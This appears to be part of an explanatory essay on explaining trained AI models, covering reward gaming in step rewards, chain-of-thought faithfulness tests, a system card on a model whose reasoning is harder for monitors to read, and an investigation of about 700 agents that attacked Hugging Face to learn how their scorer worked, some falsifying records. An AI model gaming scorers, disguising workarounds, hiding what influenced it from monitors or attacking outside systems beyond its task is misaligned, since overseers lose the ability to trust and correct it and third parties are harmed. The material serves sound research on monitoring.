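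Step rewards require someone to check the steps, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a legal argument. They can also change the task. If every correct line earns a point, a model can earn more by splitting 17 × 20 into two multiplications by 10. In the video study, half of the reward for the box-pushing game Sokoban was the share of moves that obeyed the rules, so a video of a player making only legal moves could earn up to half the reward without solving the puzzle.

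### What a rubric leaves out about the trained model

Rubric scores explain an answer's grade. To explain why the model wrote "The contract ends on 1 May", a developer would also need to know what the model had learned to do. Training rewarded summaries that gave the end date, but the model may have learned to write a date near the end of every summary. Both habits earn the same 3 points on contracts that have an end date. A developer could tell them apart by testing the model on a contract without one, because a model with the second habit would invent a date. For that model, the rubric's label would be as misleading as "coin" was for the agent that had learned to run right.

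*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* describes a model that could meet some of the checker's criteria while producing implausible images. This happened when the researchers removed the usual training penalty for drifting away from the original model. A developer who looked only at the scores for those criteria would have seen an improvement.

Rubrics are still useful for comparing alternatives. A developer could stop the model halfway through a summary, have it continue 100 times with the end date and 100 times without, and compare the average score on each criterion. The water-tank system did the same with its controller. This would forecast what each choice leads to, but it would not show that the model made the choice because of that forecast, since the model computes no such scores when it writes.

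### Whether the written reasoning mentions the cause

Unlike game-playing agents, language models write out their reasoning before giving a result, and this "chain of thought" is a source of explanation. Anyone who reads answer D can find the two mistakes that the reward missed.

But D also shows why the text may not be reliable. The checker examined only the result, so training rewarded the faulty reasoning along with the correct number. Such a reward gives the model little incentive to describe accurately how it reached a result. One advantage for explanation is that the model gets no reward for making its reasoning sound good.

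Researchers test the reasoning by adding a hint to the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint. The researchers then add a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is some other option, chosen at random. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer, and usually count the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

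*Lie to Me* (2026) looked for the hint separately in the reasoning and in the answer that the user sees. Three models had a particularly large gap:

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models nearly always mention the hint in their reasoning but almost never in their answers. They are extreme cases, and the study found large differences between models. In every model family, the reasoning was less faithful about hints that relied on social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule.

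*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against judging faithfulness only by searching for the hint's words, because a model may mention the professor's answer just to compare it with an answer it had already reached without relying on the hint. The paper's experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so its results may not carry over to the largest ones.

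Chance causes another problem for the test. Suppose a model picks option B in 20% of its attempts without the hint and in 60% with it. About a third of the B answers given with the hint would probably have occurred anyway, and no one can tell from a single answer whether the hint caused it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) compares many attempts by a model to study how hints affect its answers. A hint changes how often the model gives each answer even when its reasoning never mentions the hint. The change could come from one plainly illogical step or from a slight bias in many sentences, and it could enter early, when the model frames the question, or late, when it weighs the evidence. To find out, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and see how the answers shift.

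In the made-up example above, a researcher might take reasoning that the model wrote with the hint, paste its opening sentences after the question without the hint, and let the model finish. If the model still chose B only 20% of the time after three sentences but 55% after four, the fourth sentence would account for most of the hint's effect. That sentence might read "Option B also fits the second condition", with no mention of a professor. A user who read it would learn how the argument reached B, but not why the model looked for arguments in favour of B.

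### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to infer facts about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information.

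OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measurements, in which another model, called the monitor, answers a question about Astra's behaviour after Astra has worked on a task. The monitor sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final output, or everything. Some questions, like the hint test, are about whether a change to the task influenced the answer. Others are about which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its work has some property, such as cheating on a programming test. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of other cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor gains nothing by always answering yes.

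In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, monitors that saw only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and more often left its reasoning empty or nearly empty, which left monitors with little or nothing to explain its behavior. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer reasoning.

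In two of the tests, Astra's reasoning remained harder to monitor even at the same length. The change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. This is worse than no explanation, because it gives a reader no reason to look for another cause. In the test that used health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did. The three models in *Lie to Me* showed the opposite pattern, in which the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A user therefore can't assume that either the reasoning or the answer is the more reliable guide to what influenced the model.

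Astra's wording also made a difference. In tests with coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol's reasoning more often identified a workaround as a workaround, while Astra's tended to describe it as ordinary programming. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. Across all the tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than monitors that saw only actions.

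OpenAI says its findings about Astra avoiding monitors come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid them. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and it found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside unrelated text. If Astra cannot do this, tasks that require written reasoning should still leave a readable trace. But OpenAI concludes that it also needs ways to audit models that do not rely on reading their reasoning.

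A change in model design could make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass its internal activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This lets a model do more of its work without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune cites feared that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

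### A motive inferred from written records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks with an automated scorer, when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to their tasks.

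Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To study motives, they chose the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. They then had other AI agents read the records and label every reason for joining that they found:

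| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so these counts don't show which motive was the main one. The AI analysts also picked one primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR thinks the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent could study another agent's record to learn how the scorer had treated it. Many agents joined the attack without a definite idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful.

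An accurate description of the scoring rule would not have revealed this motive. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents inferred that the scorer would read their records and reject any other solution. This belief appeared in their reasoning, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

There are good reasons to take the agents' reasoning seriously in this case. The agents wrote freely about actions they recognised as outside their task, and they seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read this. METR suggests that they may have learned to write so openly because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. The investigators could also compare the agents' private reasoning with the messages they sent and the actions they took.

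The motive labels are weaker evidence. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It had no time to inspect the labels closely and can't rule out that the analysts misled it on purpose. The records also had small gaps, and agents had falsified short passages in about 7% of the records, although every falsification METR found was a minor test.

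The investigators also could not experiment on the model behind the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. With access, they could have given some agents a full description of the scorer at the start. Agents whose main goal was to understand the scorer should then have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, while agents whose goal was to get solutions should still have attacked as before.
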